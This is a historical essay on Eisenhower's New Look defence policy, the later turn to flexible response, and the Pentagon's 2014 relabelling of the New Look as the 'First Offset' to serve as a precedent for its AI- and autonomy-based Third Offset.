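# Eisenhower's New Look as the "First Offset" and as a precedent for military AI

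## What was the New Look, and how were nuclear weapons meant to make up for Soviet numbers?

The New Look was the defence policy that President Dwight D. Eisenhower adopted in 1953, his first year in office. The United States relied on nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union, so it kept fewer soldiers and spent less money. The press took the name from a women's fashion of a few years earlier. In 2014 Pentagon officials began calling the policy the "First Offset" because they wanted a precedent for a programme built on artificial intelligence.

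Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to attack. A state can deter by punishment, threatening retaliation so damaging that no gain would be worth it, or by denial, keeping enough force in place that an attack would probably fail. A threat of punishment works only as far as the opponent believes the state would carry it out, which strategists call credibility. Denial had traditionally relied on conventional forces, meaning troops, tanks, ships and aircraft armed with non-nuclear weapons. In 1953 US officials believed that the United States and its allies had too few of these.

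### The problem in 1953

The Korean War (1950–1953) had raised American military spending to almost $44 billion a year and put more than 3.5 million people in uniform. Western analysts at the time estimated that the Soviet army had about 175 divisions. The US Army had 20, five of them in Europe. In October 1953 the National Security Council (1953), the president's committee for foreign and military policy, judged that the forces in Western Europe could inflict heavy losses on an attacker but could not stop a full-scale attack from overrunning the region. Even with the German divisions then planned, it expected them to lose a considerable part of the territory at the outset.

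Eisenhower objected to trying to match Soviet numbers because of what decades of that effort would do to the country. The official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1953-1954* (Watson 1998), shows that he was already making this argument in the 1952 campaign, when he called for both "security and solvency". The Council later argued that excessive government spending leads to inflationary deficits or "repressive taxation". It reasoned that inflation eats into savings and makes economic controls necessary, while high taxes weaken the incentive to work and invest, and that an economy damaged in either way can no longer support a large defence. The federal deficit for fiscal 1953 was $9.4 billion, and tax rates were close to their Second World War peak.

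The Council admitted (in paragraph 26 of its policy paper) that nobody could fix in advance the level at which spending does serious damage. The economic case was therefore a judgement about risk, and Eisenhower's cabinet disputed it. In the minutes of the National Security Council (1953) for 7 October, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson pointed out that the American standard of living had never been higher and called it foolish to insist that the country could spend no more. Treasury Secretary George Humphrey thought the military "ought to be so damned dollar conscious that it hurts". Eisenhower answered that Americans would accept sacrifices for one, two or three years, but that over an indefinite period the government could get them only by compulsion, and it would then have given up the way of life it was defending.

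### Why smaller forces needed a new strategy

The administration first tried simply to cut military spending. In March 1953 Budget Director Joseph Dodge proposed cuts of $4.3 billion in fiscal 1954 (which began in July 1953) and $9.4 billion in fiscal 1955. The services calculated that the Army would drop from 20 divisions to 12, and that the Air Force, which was aiming for 143 wings, would fall to 79. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, replied that such reductions would pose "a grave threat to the survival of our allies". The administration gave up on balancing the budget by 1955.

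So saving the money would require a change of strategy. On 13 October Admiral Arthur Radford, the new chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Council that he and his colleagues could not in conscience propose smaller forces as things stood, but might be able to if they could plan on the assumption that the United States would use nuclear weapons at once in any war. Watson identifies two savings this implied. Planners could prepare for one kind of war instead of several (conventional and atomic, each of them limited or general), and the firepower of the new weapons would replace manpower. Britain had made the same move in 1952, under the pressure of a financial crisis.

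Three days later Wilson told the Chiefs to assume that American forces would use nuclear weapons "whenever it is of military advantage to do so". In the same directive he told them to plan for between 2.5 and 3 million men, when about 3.5 million were serving. The size of the saving thus came first, and the Chiefs had to find a strategy to fit it. Watson grants that the strategy also had military grounds, including advances in weapons technology and the fact that American forces were tied down overseas with almost nothing in reserve.

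### What NSC 162/2 laid down

NSC 162/2, a top-secret paper that Eisenhower approved on 30 October 1953, set out the policy. It opens with two "basic problems": meeting the Soviet threat, and doing so without seriously weakening the economy or undermining American values and institutions. This wording was a compromise. The Treasury and the Budget Bureau had wanted to list economic weakness as a threat alongside Soviet power, while their opponents wanted security costs met first. Eisenhower settled the dispute by moving a sentence from later in the draft to the front. The final wording ranks the Soviet threat first and treats the economy as a limit on how to meet it. Paragraph 34 accordingly calls for the necessary strength "at the lowest feasible cost", while paragraph 40 states that the country must still pay whatever its security requires.

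Paragraph 9a, the military core, calls for strong armed forces, with the "emphasis" on being able to strike back at an attacker and do "massive retaliatory damage". It also calls for forces ready to meet aggression at the start and an industrial base that could win a general war. The Joint Chiefs objected to the word "emphasis" because they wanted a posture that would *include* the retaliatory force without ranking it above the rest. Admiral Robert Carney, the head of the Navy, warned against relying on a single type of force. In the minutes of the National Security Council (1953) for 29 October, Eisenhower replied that he liked the word because it set a priority, and he did not want to build up every type of strength equally. He cared more about deterring a war than winning one, and he thought retaliatory power was the best deterrent. He refused to let the record show a dissent by the Chiefs.

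American nuclear weapons were not enough without allies. In paragraph 12 the Council conceded that the United States could not meet its defence needs without them "even at exorbitant cost". Its bombers needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets, and the Council wrote in paragraph 35 that the ground forces for countering local attacks "must be supplied largely by our allies". America would provide the nuclear threat, and Europeans and Asians would provide most of the infantry. But the Council recorded that many of those allies feared a general war and doubted that they could afford larger armies. It also warned that pulling American divisions out of Europe or the Far East would look like a loss of interest and weaken the alliance.

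In December the Joint Chiefs set force levels to carry out the policy. By mid-1957 the Army was to shrink by almost a third, to 1 million men in 14 divisions. The Navy would lose about 15 per cent of its people and the Marine Corps about 20 per cent. Only the Air Force would grow, to 975,000 men and 137 wings. Tactical nuclear weapons, which were shorter-range weapons for use against forces on or near the battlefield, would support smaller American units abroad. A mobile reserve in the United States would be ready to reinforce any threatened area. In Europe, then, deterrence rested mainly on punishment, with tactical nuclear weapons adding an element of denial. The plan depended on things that did not yet exist, including German and Japanese armies and a large supply of nuclear weapons by 1957. Watson observes that the planners apparently took both for granted and did not list them among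 their assumptions.

### What paragraph 39b authorised

NSC 162/2 states in its best-known sentence, in paragraph 39b, that the United States would consider its nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions" if fighting broke out. The Council kept this secret, and within weeks the State and Defense Departments were disagreeing about what it meant.

Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, explained how the State Department read the paragraph. Under this reading, the paragraph allowed the military to plan on having nuclear weapons available and implied that the civilian Atomic Energy Commission should hand over most of them to the armed forces, but it did not commit the United States to using them in every conflict. In a limited war, the president would have to consider whether nuclear use would widen the fighting, drive away allies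 or provoke a nuclear reply. The decision would be obvious in some cases, such as an "atomic Pearl Harbor", and officials might identify certain battlefield uses in advance. Smith thought the president should decide the rest case by case.

Defense had been planning on broader use of nuclear weapons. Wilson's directive of 16 October made military advantage the only test, and the Chiefs' plan of December provided for tactical nuclear support both in a general war and "in a local aggression". Eisenhower's remarks on 7 October fall between Defense's position and the narrower one. He told the Chiefs that they should count on nuclear weapons in a general war but should not plan to use them in "minor affairs", and that the final decision was his.

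The Army could shrink safely only if nuclear weapons would replace soldiers in smaller wars as well as in the largest one. In the State Department's view, the president might decide against using them in a local war, and he would then need the conventional forces that the plan was cutting.

Allied consent raised a similar difficulty, since paragraph 39b also called for obtaining allies' permission in advance to use weapons from bases on their soil. Eisenhower would not let this become a veto. A White House (1954) memorandum records his position in December 1954 that if American forces were to stay in Europe, the United States must remain free to use nuclear weapons first when those forces were threatened.

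### A limit the drafters foresaw

NSC 162/2 also predicted how the policy would lose its effectiveness. Paragraph 6b describes a coming "atomic plenty", when each side would have enough bombs and means of delivery to do critical damage to the other, and neither could prevent a major reply. The Council expected a stalemate in which both would hesitate to start a general war, though Soviet leaders might be tempted to launch a surprise attack if they came to believe it could destroy the American capacity to retaliate.

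Paragraph 6c applies this to smaller attacks. As general war grew more destructive for both sides, the threat of it would become "less available as a sanction against local aggression". In 1953 the Soviet Union could already do serious damage to the United States, but only by sending bombers on one-way missions. Once it could cripple the country, an American president who answered a border attack with a general nuclear strike would risk the destruction of American cities over a limited stake. Soviet leaders would therefore have less reason to expect him to carry out the threat, even though the strike would be as destructive as ever.

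The Council considered the nuclear advantage temporary. At the end of the paper, it set the aim of using the time before both sides had plenty of nuclear weapons to build a position from which the West could negotiate. It considered its conclusions valid only while no surprise attack could knock out the retaliatory force. It gave no dates, and it did not explain what would deter local attacks once the nuclear threat had faded, beyond allied troops and a reserve that the Chiefs had yet to assemble.

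### Dulles's speech and "massive retaliation"

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles explained the policy to the public in a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations in New York on 12 January 1954. In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, Dulles (1954) began by complaining that American policy since the war had consisted of emergency reactions, which are expensive and leave the initiative to the enemy. If the enemy can choose the time, place and method of fighting, the defender has to be ready for everything, "in the Arctic and in the Tropics", with old weapons and new. Dulles quoted Lenin on stretching opponents until they reach "practical bankruptcy". He argued for depending mainly on "a great capacity to retaliate, instantly, by means and at places of our choosing", so that the military could select its means instead of multiplying them.

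He compared this to a town that relies on locks rather than an armed guard in every house, and on a police system that punishes burglars reliably enough to deter most of them. The comparison shows why punishment can be cheaper than denial, but it leaves out the difficulty in paragraph 6c, because police do not put their own town at risk by arresting a burglar.

Dulles said that "local defense will always be important", but that no local defence could by itself contain the land power of the communist world, so it needed "the further deterrent of massive retaliatory power". The phrase "massive retaliation" leaves out local defence, and it came to stand for a threat to answer any aggression with a large nuclear strike. Ten weeks after the speech, TIME's *The New Focus* (1954) described a "confused discussion" across the country about what he had meant. According to TIME's *Emphasis on Capacity*,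 Dulles told reporters that he had never promised to retaliate instantly in every case: "The essential thing is to have the capacity". Radford added in March that a country that could only launch a massive atomic attack could be "a prisoner of its own military posture".

These corrections were accurate about the text of the speech. Democratic critics looked instead at the budget, where the Army and Navy were shrinking, and asked what options the country would have in a crisis besides massive retaliation. Watson largely agrees with them. He concludes that the December 1953 plan could have supported several strategies, but that the spending decisions of the next two years pushed it decisively towards massive retaliation.

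### Was it cheap?

Dulles had promised "more basic security at less cost". The table compares Watson's figures for actual defence spending with the targets the administration adopted in April 1953. Dollar amounts are in billions, and Army strength is as of the end of each fiscal year.

| Fiscal year | Target | Actual | Army | Air Force | Army's share | Army strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
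| 1953 | – | 43.9 | 16.6 | 15.2 | 38% | 1.53 million |
| 1954 | 43.2 | 40.3 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 32% | 1.40 million |
| 1955 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 8.9 | 16.4 | 25% | 1.11 million |
| 1956 | 35.0 | 35.8 | 8.7 | 16.7 | 24% | 1.03 million |

Spending fell by $8.1 billion, or 18 per cent, in three years. Nearly all of this came from the Army, whose spending fell by $7.9 billion, while cuts in the Navy roughly paid for the growth of the Air Force. Eisenhower intended this trade. In a letter of January 1955, printed in the Department of Defense's *Semiannual Report of the Secretary of Defense* (1955), he asked for forces that made "maximum use of science and technology in order to minimize numbers in men".

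It is harder to say how much of the saving came from the New Look, because the Korean War ended in the first month of fiscal 1954 and any president would have cut the Army afterwards. A fairer comparison is with the cost of the force goals that Eisenhower inherited from Harry Truman, which officials had estimated at $45 billion a year for three years and $40 billion a year after that. Spending over fiscal 1954 to 1956 totaled about $23 billion less than that estimate, although the estimate was made before the armistice.

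The savings then stopped. The administration never got spending down to the $33 billion a year it had planned from fiscal 1957 onwards. A later issue of the Defense Department's *Semiannual Report of the Secretary of Defense* said that officials had raised their estimates for fiscal 1958 to exploit scientific advances and expected the same pressure to continue. For fiscal 1961, TIME reported, Eisenhower asked for $41 billion, about what Truman's goals would have cost. Prices had risen by roughly a tenth, but the economy had grown a good deal faster, so defence took about 9 per cent of national output in 1960, down from about 14 per cent in 1953. Eisenhower's own test was the strain on the economy, and by that test he succeeded, although economic growth accounted for much of the fall in defence's share.

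The Army continued to bear the cuts. By 1960 it was down to about 870,000 soldiers, and its $9.4 billion in the 1961 defence budget was 23 per cent of the total. Over the same years the nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads to more than 18,000, according to figures the government later declassified. Most of the cost of making them does not appear in the defence figures above, because the Atomic Energy Commission paid for it from a separate budget of roughly $2 billion a year. The defence figures do include the means of delivery. The 1961 budget set aside $6 billion for missiles and their bases and $5.2 billion for aircraft, together more than the Army's entire share. Not all of these were for nuclear attack, but the sum also leaves out crews and running costs. Each new generation of Soviet weapons gave Washington another reason to buy more air defence and a better-protected striking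 force, so nuclear spending had no natural limit.

Part of the early saving came from leaving the plan unfinished. The mobile reserve, which was to deal with attacks too large for local forces, did not exist when the Joint Chiefs reported to Wilson on the state of the forces in March 1955. Crises in the Far East had kept the troops intended for it abroad, and the administration accepted the risk rather than pay for more. Transport was shrinking too. The Navy expected its amphibious ships to be able to land one and a third divisions by mid-1956, down from two, and the Air Force had cut its planned troop-carrier wings from 17 to 11, explaining that its programme was "oriented primarily to the requirements for general war".

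## Why did the Kennedy administration turn to flexible response?

John F. Kennedy took office in January 1961 believing that Eisenhower's policy left a president too few choices between giving way and nuclear war. He adopted flexible response, a policy of keeping forces suited to every level of conflict, from guerrilla fighting to general war. Army generals had been arguing for a similar policy since the mid-1950s. They reasoned that the nuclear threat would count for less once the Soviet Union could retaliate in kind, a weakness the National Security Council had foreseen in 1953.

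### The credibility problem

An opponent has reason to believe a threat only if carrying it out would harm the side making it less than giving way would. The table applies this test to a Soviet attack on a small American ally. It uses invented numbers for the total harm to the United States from each response, before and after the Soviet Union gains the ability to strike American cities.

| American response | Cost before | Cost after |
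|---|---|---|
| Give way | 10 | 10 |
| Launch a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union | 4 | 504 |
| Defend the ally with conventional forces | 7 | 7 |

The ally is worth the same in both columns. At first, a president who launches the strike loses some bombers and some friends abroad, which is better than losing the ally, so Soviet leaders should expect him to strike. Later he would also lose his cities, so he would do better to give way. Even a 1.2 per cent chance of Soviet retaliation raises the expected loss from striking to 10 (4, plus 1.2 per cent of 500), which is no better than giving way. The critics wanted more conventional defence because it is worth its cost in both columns.

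Defenders of the nuclear threat could use the same arithmetic in reply. If the Soviet Union would gain 10 from the attack and lose 500 in an American strike, a 2 per cent chance of the strike is enough to cancel the gain. Hackett (1989), in *The General and the President*, describes deterrence as a strategy of risks, which can work if the enemy is merely uncertain what will happen. Whether the threat worked therefore depended a good deal on how Soviet leaders weighed small chances of disaster, which nobody in Washington could measure, and on what was at stake. A president would more plausibly risk American cities for West Germany than for an island off the coast of China, so the critics' case was strongest for small and distant conflicts.

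The Soviet Union built up its nuclear capability over about eight years. After it exploded an atomic bomb in August 1949, officials under Truman expected a nuclear stalemate by 1954, according to *The Development of the American Theory of Limited War, 1945-63* (Cannon, 1989). The Soviet Union tested its first hydrogen device in August 1953. By 1955 it had an intercontinental jet bomber and hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry, according to *The Army and the New Look* (U.S. Army Office of the Chief of Military History). In 1957 it tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite.

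The United States still had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1960, and the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles ready when Kennedy took office. The two countries were approaching nuclear parity, in which each side can do the other unacceptable damage whoever strikes first, but had not fully reached it.

### The critics, 1954–1960

A critique published two months after Dulles's speech raised the credibility problem. *Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), republished on the website Teaching American History, points out that nuclear retaliation is a sure deterrent only for a country with a monopoly or a vast superiority.

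The author also worried that the United States might carry out the threat. A president facing a local attack could once do nothing, resist on the spot as in Korea, or strike the source with atomic bombs. Cutting conventional forces made local resistance harder and so made the bomb more tempting. The author granted that the country could not have fought two Korean Wars at once. But Dulles had referred to cost at least 15 times in a speech of about 3,500 words, and the author reminded "the money savers" that even an endless Korean War would be cheaper than an atomic one.

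General Matthew Ridgway, who had commanded in Korea and was Army chief of staff from 1953 to 1955, made the case from inside the government. On 27 June 1955, days before he retired, he set out his objections in a letter to Wilson. *The Revolt of the Generals* (Letcher 2021) reports that Wilson classified the letter and that the *New York Times* had it within weeks. Ridgway expected parity to leave neither side with a nuclear advantage. Soviet leaders could then create situations in which nuclear weapons were useless, and American forces would be too weak to respond because preparations for general war had left only "by-products or leftovers" for smaller conflicts. He also thought massive retaliation was immoral, and he argued that an army would need more men on an atomic battlefield, not fewer as the New Look assumed.

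Wilson called the letter "not very important", TIME reported, and Eisenhower described the Army's view as "in a sense, parochial".

Ridgway's successor, General Maxwell Taylor, made the same argument for four years. In March 1956 he presented a paper on flexible response to the other service chiefs, who, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, saw it as a sales pitch for the Army. In the OSD Historical Office's *Oral History Interview with General Maxwell D. Taylor* (1983), he recalled that the Joint Chiefs usually split four to one against him. After Radford left in 1957, the Navy and the Marines sided with Taylor, giving him a three-to-two majority. The policy did not change, and after retiring in 1959 Taylor took his case to the public in a book, *The Uncertain Trumpet* (1960).

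Taylor reasoned that neither side would deliberately start a general nuclear war, since both would lose. Soviet leaders would therefore prefer smaller attacks, and a United States that could not answer them would gradually lose its position in the world. He wanted the country to renounce its reliance on massive retaliation and prepare to respond "anywhere, any time, with weapons and forces appropriate to the situation", as quoted in *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* (American Foreign Relations). This meant restoring the Army to its strength at the end of the Korean War and giving it a mobile reserve and the aircraft to carry it. Taylor also wanted his troops to have tactical nuclear weapons.

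The Army stood to gain from this, and Taylor made no apology for representing it, saying "that's what I was paid for". *The Airborne Mafia*, a 2025 history of Ridgway, Taylor and other paratroop commanders, describes their fight for the Army's survival as an institution. According to the book, the generals caricatured Eisenhower's strategy by leaving out its alliances, military aid and covert operations. Their interest in the Army's survival is a good reason to distrust their estimates of how many soldiers the country needed. It is a weaker reason to doubt the credibility argument, which the National Security Council had accepted before any of them made it. Dulles also came to accept the argument in part. Within a few years of his speech, he told a Defense Department conference that massive retaliation "has certain weaknesses", as the State Department's Office of the Historian records in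 *122. Editorial Note*.

Eisenhower's belief that a war with the Soviet Union could not stay limited was a better answer than the charge of parochialism. In May 1956 he told Taylor that it was fatuous to imagine the two countries in a life-and-death struggle without nuclear weapons. If he was right, extra divisions would add little in Europe, because any war large enough to need them would turn nuclear. He also doubted that smaller wars elsewhere were worth fighting. Hackett quotes his later remark that he saw no sense in "costly small wars" that could not bring decisive results.

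The two men disagreed about whether governments already at war would hold back their most powerful weapons. Korea was some evidence for Taylor's view, since the United States had fought there for three years without using nuclear weapons. But the American and Soviet armies had not met in Korea, and neither country's survival had been at risk.

### The Pentomic division

While he argued for more conventional strength, Taylor was also rebuilding the Army to fight with nuclear weapons. A single nuclear shell could destroy massed troops, so units would have to spread out, gather quickly to attack, and scatter again before the enemy could fire back. From 1956 Taylor replaced the infantry division's traditional three regiments with five "battle groups", each able to fight on its own. The Army called this the Pentomic division, from the Greek for five and "atomic". It had 13,500 men, down from about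 17,000. Its artillery could fire conventional or nuclear rounds, and the Army later added the Davy Crockett, a nuclear gun on a tripod with a range of only a few miles.

All the regular divisions had converted by 1958, but within about five years the Army was abandoning the design. The Army had too few of the reliable radios and armoured carriers that scattered units needed. A division commander had to direct five battle groups and their supporting units himself, with no brigade headquarters in between. Each battle group was also too weak for a long conventional fight. The design also hurt the Army politically, because Eisenhower saw the smaller division as an opportunity to cut the Army further. In 1961 the Kennedy administration approved a replacement with three brigade headquarters, to which a commander could attach whatever mix of battalions the task required.

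Teaching changed along with the organisation. In the late 1950s, officers at the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth spent as many as 600 hours studying the nuclear battlefield. *The Airborne Mafia* puts the figure at 53 hours in 1961 and 16 in 1966.

### What Kennedy changed, and what he did not

Kennedy used the generals' arguments in his campaign and attacked Eisenhower over a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out not to exist. Kennedy brought Taylor into the White House as his military representative in 1961 and made him chairman of the Joint Chiefs the next year.

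The new administration soon raised the defence budget by 15 per cent and doubled the Army's strategic reserve. After the crisis over Berlin in 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara increased the number of combat-ready divisions from 11 to 16, which he estimated would be enough for a major war in Europe or Asia and a minor crisis elsewhere. The Air Force gained more tactical fighter wings, and planners revised the nuclear war plan to give the president options short of an all-out strike. By 1966 the Army's share of the budget had overtaken the Navy's and equalled the Air Force's. Kennedy had a particular interest in guerrilla warfare, and the Special Forces at Fort Bragg grew from fewer than 1,000 people to more than 12,000.

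Kennedy's break with Eisenhower was less sharp than the 1960 campaign suggested. In 1957 the Army set aside four divisions for rapid deployment, which supplied the mobile reserve that the New Look had lacked. Eisenhower sent more than 14,000 soldiers and marines to Lebanon in 1958, and the following year he revised his security policy to allow more flexibility.

Kennedy also expanded the nuclear force. By mid-1964 the United States had doubled the number of Minuteman intercontinental missiles that Eisenhower had ordered and added ten submarines armed with Polaris missiles. In Europe, where Taylor had most wanted an alternative to massive retaliation, American nuclear warheads rose to about 7,000 by the middle of the decade. NATO did not formally adopt flexible response until 1967. The historian Francis Gavin has called the policy in Europe largely a myth, because American officials changed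 their public statements far more than their plans and deployments. On this evidence, flexible response added conventional forces without replacing much of the nuclear force.

### The recount of Soviet divisions

Whether NATO could hold Europe without nuclear weapons depended on the size of the Soviet army. Western officials had planned for years against 175 Soviet divisions. In the 1960s McNamara's analysts noticed that the Soviet army had about two million soldiers, roughly twice as many as the American one, but on paper had more than ten times as many divisions. They concluded that many of these divisions were undermanned and would need reservists before they could fight, and that even a full Soviet division was much smaller than an American one with its supporting troops. By their count of soldiers and equipment, the two alliances in Europe were far closer in strength than officials had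 assumed.

This weakens part of the case for the New Look. If the numbers were already inflated in 1953, Eisenhower had more of an alternative to nuclear weapons than he knew. The analysis calls for some caution, because McNamara's analysts worked for an administration that wanted conventional defence to look feasible, and because skeleton divisions can be filled within weeks. European governments had their own reason to resist the conclusion, because even a successful conventional defence would have been fought across their territory.

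### Peace in the 1950s and war in Vietnam

Eisenhower's defenders point out that the United States fought no general war while he was president, and Letcher credits nuclear deterrence with eight years of peace and prosperity. Hackett adds that smaller forces gave the country fewer opportunities to intervene. He lists crises where it might otherwise have sent troops, including Indochina in 1954 and the Hungarian revolt of 1956. In Indochina, Radford recommended air strikes, possibly nuclear ones, to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, but Ridgway opposed him. Army planners then estimated that an invasion of North Vietnam would take seven American divisions and might cost $3.5 billion a year, and Eisenhower did not intervene.

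The absence of a general war is weak evidence of which policy was better, because none broke out under flexible response either. In the 1950s, the United States also relied on the nuclear threat mostly under favourable conditions, before Soviet missiles could reach American cities in any number. And it remains uncertain whether Soviet leaders wanted to attack Western Europe.

The main charge against flexible response is that it eased the way into Vietnam. Conventional forces were a credible threat because a president could realistically use them, but that also meant he might use them too readily. Cannon writes that Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson and their advisers saw Vietnam as a fair test of the country's new ability to fight limited wars. In the autumn of 1961, after a mission to Saigon, Taylor recommended sending about 8,000 troops and judged the risk of backing into a major Asian war "not impressive".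 Kennedy declined to send combat units but increased the number of advisers and support personnel from about 900 to more than 11,000 by the end of 1962. Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes the journalist Thomas Ricks, who traces the Army's "doomed voyage to Vietnam" partly to its search for a mission in the mid-1950s.

Ricks draws the connection too directly. Taylor had written mainly about conventional forces, and Kennedy was the one enthusiastic about fighting guerrillas. As ambassador in Saigon, Taylor argued against sending ground troops until Johnson decided otherwise in April 1965. A larger army made that decision easier to carry out, but a small one had not kept Truman out of a land war in Korea in 1950, when the Army had about 590,000 soldiers, far fewer than it ever had under Eisenhower.

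## How did the New Look come to be called the First Offset?

Nobody in the Eisenhower administration called its policy an offset. The label dates from 2014, when Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, sought support for a programme of robotics and autonomous weapons by presenting it as the third in a series of offsets. In his sense, an offset strategy uses one side's advantage, usually in technology, to cancel an opponent's advantage, usually in numbers. In *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's Joint History Office, Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) call the names First and Second Offset "ahistorical".

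### The word before 2014

Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, and William Perry, his head of research, used the word "offset" for their own programme rather than the New Look. In January 1981 Brown told Congress that technology could "help offset numerical advantages of an adversary", so that the United States would not have to match its adversary "tank-for-tank or soldier-for-soldier".

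Their programme, the later Second Offset, was a response to the Soviet Union, which by the mid-1970s had largely caught up in nuclear weapons and planned to attack Western Europe with successive waves of troops. A research programme begun in 1973 recommended conventional weapons accurate enough to replace nuclear ones for many purposes. In a project called Assault Breaker, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, combined airborne sensors that could detect targets far behind the front with missiles that scattered anti-tank munitions over them. DARPA demonstrated the system in New Mexico in 1982, and two years later the chief of the Soviet general staff said that such weapons could match the effects of tactical nuclear ones. The same effort produced stealth aircraft, and the Army wrote a new doctrine, AirLand Battle, around striking deep behind enemy lines. American forces never used the new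 technology and doctrine against the Soviet army, but they used them against Iraq in 1991 and won within six weeks. Analysts still dispute how much of that victory was due to the technology and how much to the weakness of the Iraqi army.

Perry kept the term in use, listing "offset strategy" in 1997 beside containment and deterrence as part of American Cold War policy. Manea cited this remark when interviewing Work in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence* (2018). As late as August 2014, the think tank CNAS noted in *Can America Maintain Its Military-Technology Edge?* that the 1970s programme had become known as "the Offset Strategy", a name that implies there had been only one.

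Work got the connection to Eisenhower from Paul Kaminski, who had been Perry's assistant and had led the development of stealth. In a talk posted on YouTube in January 2014, Kaminski said that the United States had used an offset strategy twice, with nuclear weapons in the early 1950s and with better conventional technology from the mid-1970s, but he did not number them. Work watched the talk, discussed it with Kaminski, and later told Gentile and colleagues that it had given him the narrative "hook" he needed.

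### How Work told the story

Work was a retired Marine artillery colonel who had spent years writing about military technology at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank. He then served as under secretary of the Navy and ran CNAS for a year before returning to the Pentagon in May 2014. He believed that while the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, China and Russia had built precision missiles and air defences that could keep American forces out of a war near their borders. In January 2014 he and Shawn Brimley had published a report urging the Pentagon to prepare for war in "the Robotic Age". He had therefore worked out most of his programme before he linked it to the history of earlier offsets.

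Work drew his practical lessons from the 1970s. He consulted Perry and concluded that change had to come from the top, address a specific military problem and begin with small successes. The parallel also appealed to him because the armed forces of the 1970s had just come out of Vietnam, as those of 2014 were coming out of Iraq and Afghanistan. Eisenhower had little to teach him about running a research programme, but the New Look was a second precedent, which allowed Work to present offsets as something the United States habitually did.

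Work called publicly for a third offset in August 2014. In October Robert Martinage of CSBA published *Toward a New Offset Strategy*, which treated the New Look and Brown's programme as the two earlier cases and proposed a worldwide surveillance and strike network built around unmanned aircraft, stealth and submarines. Martinage had helped write up CSBA's earlier war games, in which American forces faced an opponent modelled on a rising China. Work's superior, Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel, made the idea official on 15 November. His speech, *A Game-Changing Third Offset Strategy* (Hagel 2014), launched a Defense Innovation Initiative that he expected to grow into the third offset. The Heritage Foundation's *The Third Offset* quotes him as saying that Eisenhower "successfully offset the Soviet Union's conventional superiority" in the 1950s by building up the nuclear deterrent. Hagel also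 applied Brown's phrase about tanks and soldiers to both the 1950s and the 1970s.

Work (2015) gave a fuller version to a Washington audience that January, in *The Third U.S. Offset Strategy and its Implications for Partners and Allies*. He said Eisenhower had estimated that the United States and its allies would need 92 divisions to have any chance of checking 175 Soviet ones. The West could not sustain a force that large, so Eisenhower turned to nuclear weapons, which in Work's telling remained a credible threat until the Soviet Union caught up in the 1970s. Brown and Perry found a new advantage in precision weapons, and China and Russia then spent two decades acquiring their own. The table shows the sequence as Work described it between 2014 and 2018.

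| Label | What the opponent had | American answer | How the advantage faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Offset, 1950s | Larger armies | Nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union reached nuclear parity |
| Second Offset, 1970s–80s | Larger armies and nuclear parity | Precision weapons, sensors, stealth | China and Russia built similar weapons |
| Third Offset, from 2014 | Precision weapons and air defences near its own territory | AI and autonomous systems | Work expected rivals to follow quickly |

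"Offsets inevitably cause adversaries and competitors to react", Work told Manea, so each successful offset creates the need for another. By 2014 the Pentagon was worried mainly about the quality and reach of Chinese and Russian weapons, rather than about being outnumbered. Work named three other differences from the earlier periods: the United States now had several possible opponents, any technological lead would not last as long, and commercial firms rather than military laboratories were developing most of the useful technology.

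He also traced the habit back to the Second World War. Planners had wanted more than 200 infantry divisions, he told Manea, but the government stopped at 90 to leave enough workers for the factories, and it counted on air power to make up the difference. By that account, the New Look was not the first offset. Most periods have examples of technology standing in for soldiers, which is a reason to treat the numbering as a way of presenting history rather than a discovery about it.

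### Where AI came in

AI was a late addition to the Third Offset. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*, Hagel named robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and advanced manufacturing. In January 2015 Work listed undersea drones, sea mines, lasers, electromagnetic guns and "advanced computing", but did not use the term "artificial intelligence".

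By November 2015 he had a "big idea". The transcript in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* has him crediting a summer study by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, whose members told him they could not prove it but believed that AI and autonomy had reached an "inflection point". He named five elements:

- learning machines that respond to cyberattacks, jamming or incoming missiles faster than people can
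- computers that help commanders make better decisions
- wearable electronics and software for individual soldiers
- crewed and uncrewed vehicles that fight together
- autonomous weapons linked to a network

His model for the second of these was a 2005 chess tournament that two amateurs with three personal computers won against grandmasters and supercomputers.

Work insisted that machines were only part of the strategy. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason 2017), he described the aim as "technology enabled operational and organizational constructs", meaning new ways of fighting and organizing units that the technology makes possible. He compared the 2010s with the years between the world wars, when several countries had radio, radar, aircraft and tanks, and the advantage went to those who combined them well. He funded war games for officers to try out new ideas, and by early 2017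 the Pentagon had a shared archive of results from more than 250 games.

Hagel had made the same claim about the past, saying that the "critical innovation" of the 1950s and the 1970s was to combine new technology with new operational concepts. This is a good description of AirLand Battle but a poor one of the New Look. The Army's main attempt to reorganise for nuclear war, the Pentomic division, was short-lived. Eisenhower's nuclear threat rested mostly on bombers and did not depend on the Army finding a better way to fight.

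### What Work kept and what he left out

Work's longer accounts still mentioned the savings. In January 2015 he said, correctly, that the New Look had let Eisenhower spend less than originally projected. In the short version he gave that November, he described the 1950s strategy as using "tactical nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack on Western Europe" and left out the budget. The omission matters because Eisenhower adopted the policy to spend less, while Hagel expected his initiative's effect on the defence budget to "scale up". The Navalist's *Upsetting the Third Offset*, a 2017 critique, argues that the "first offset" was less an effort to keep a technological lead than "defense on the cheap".

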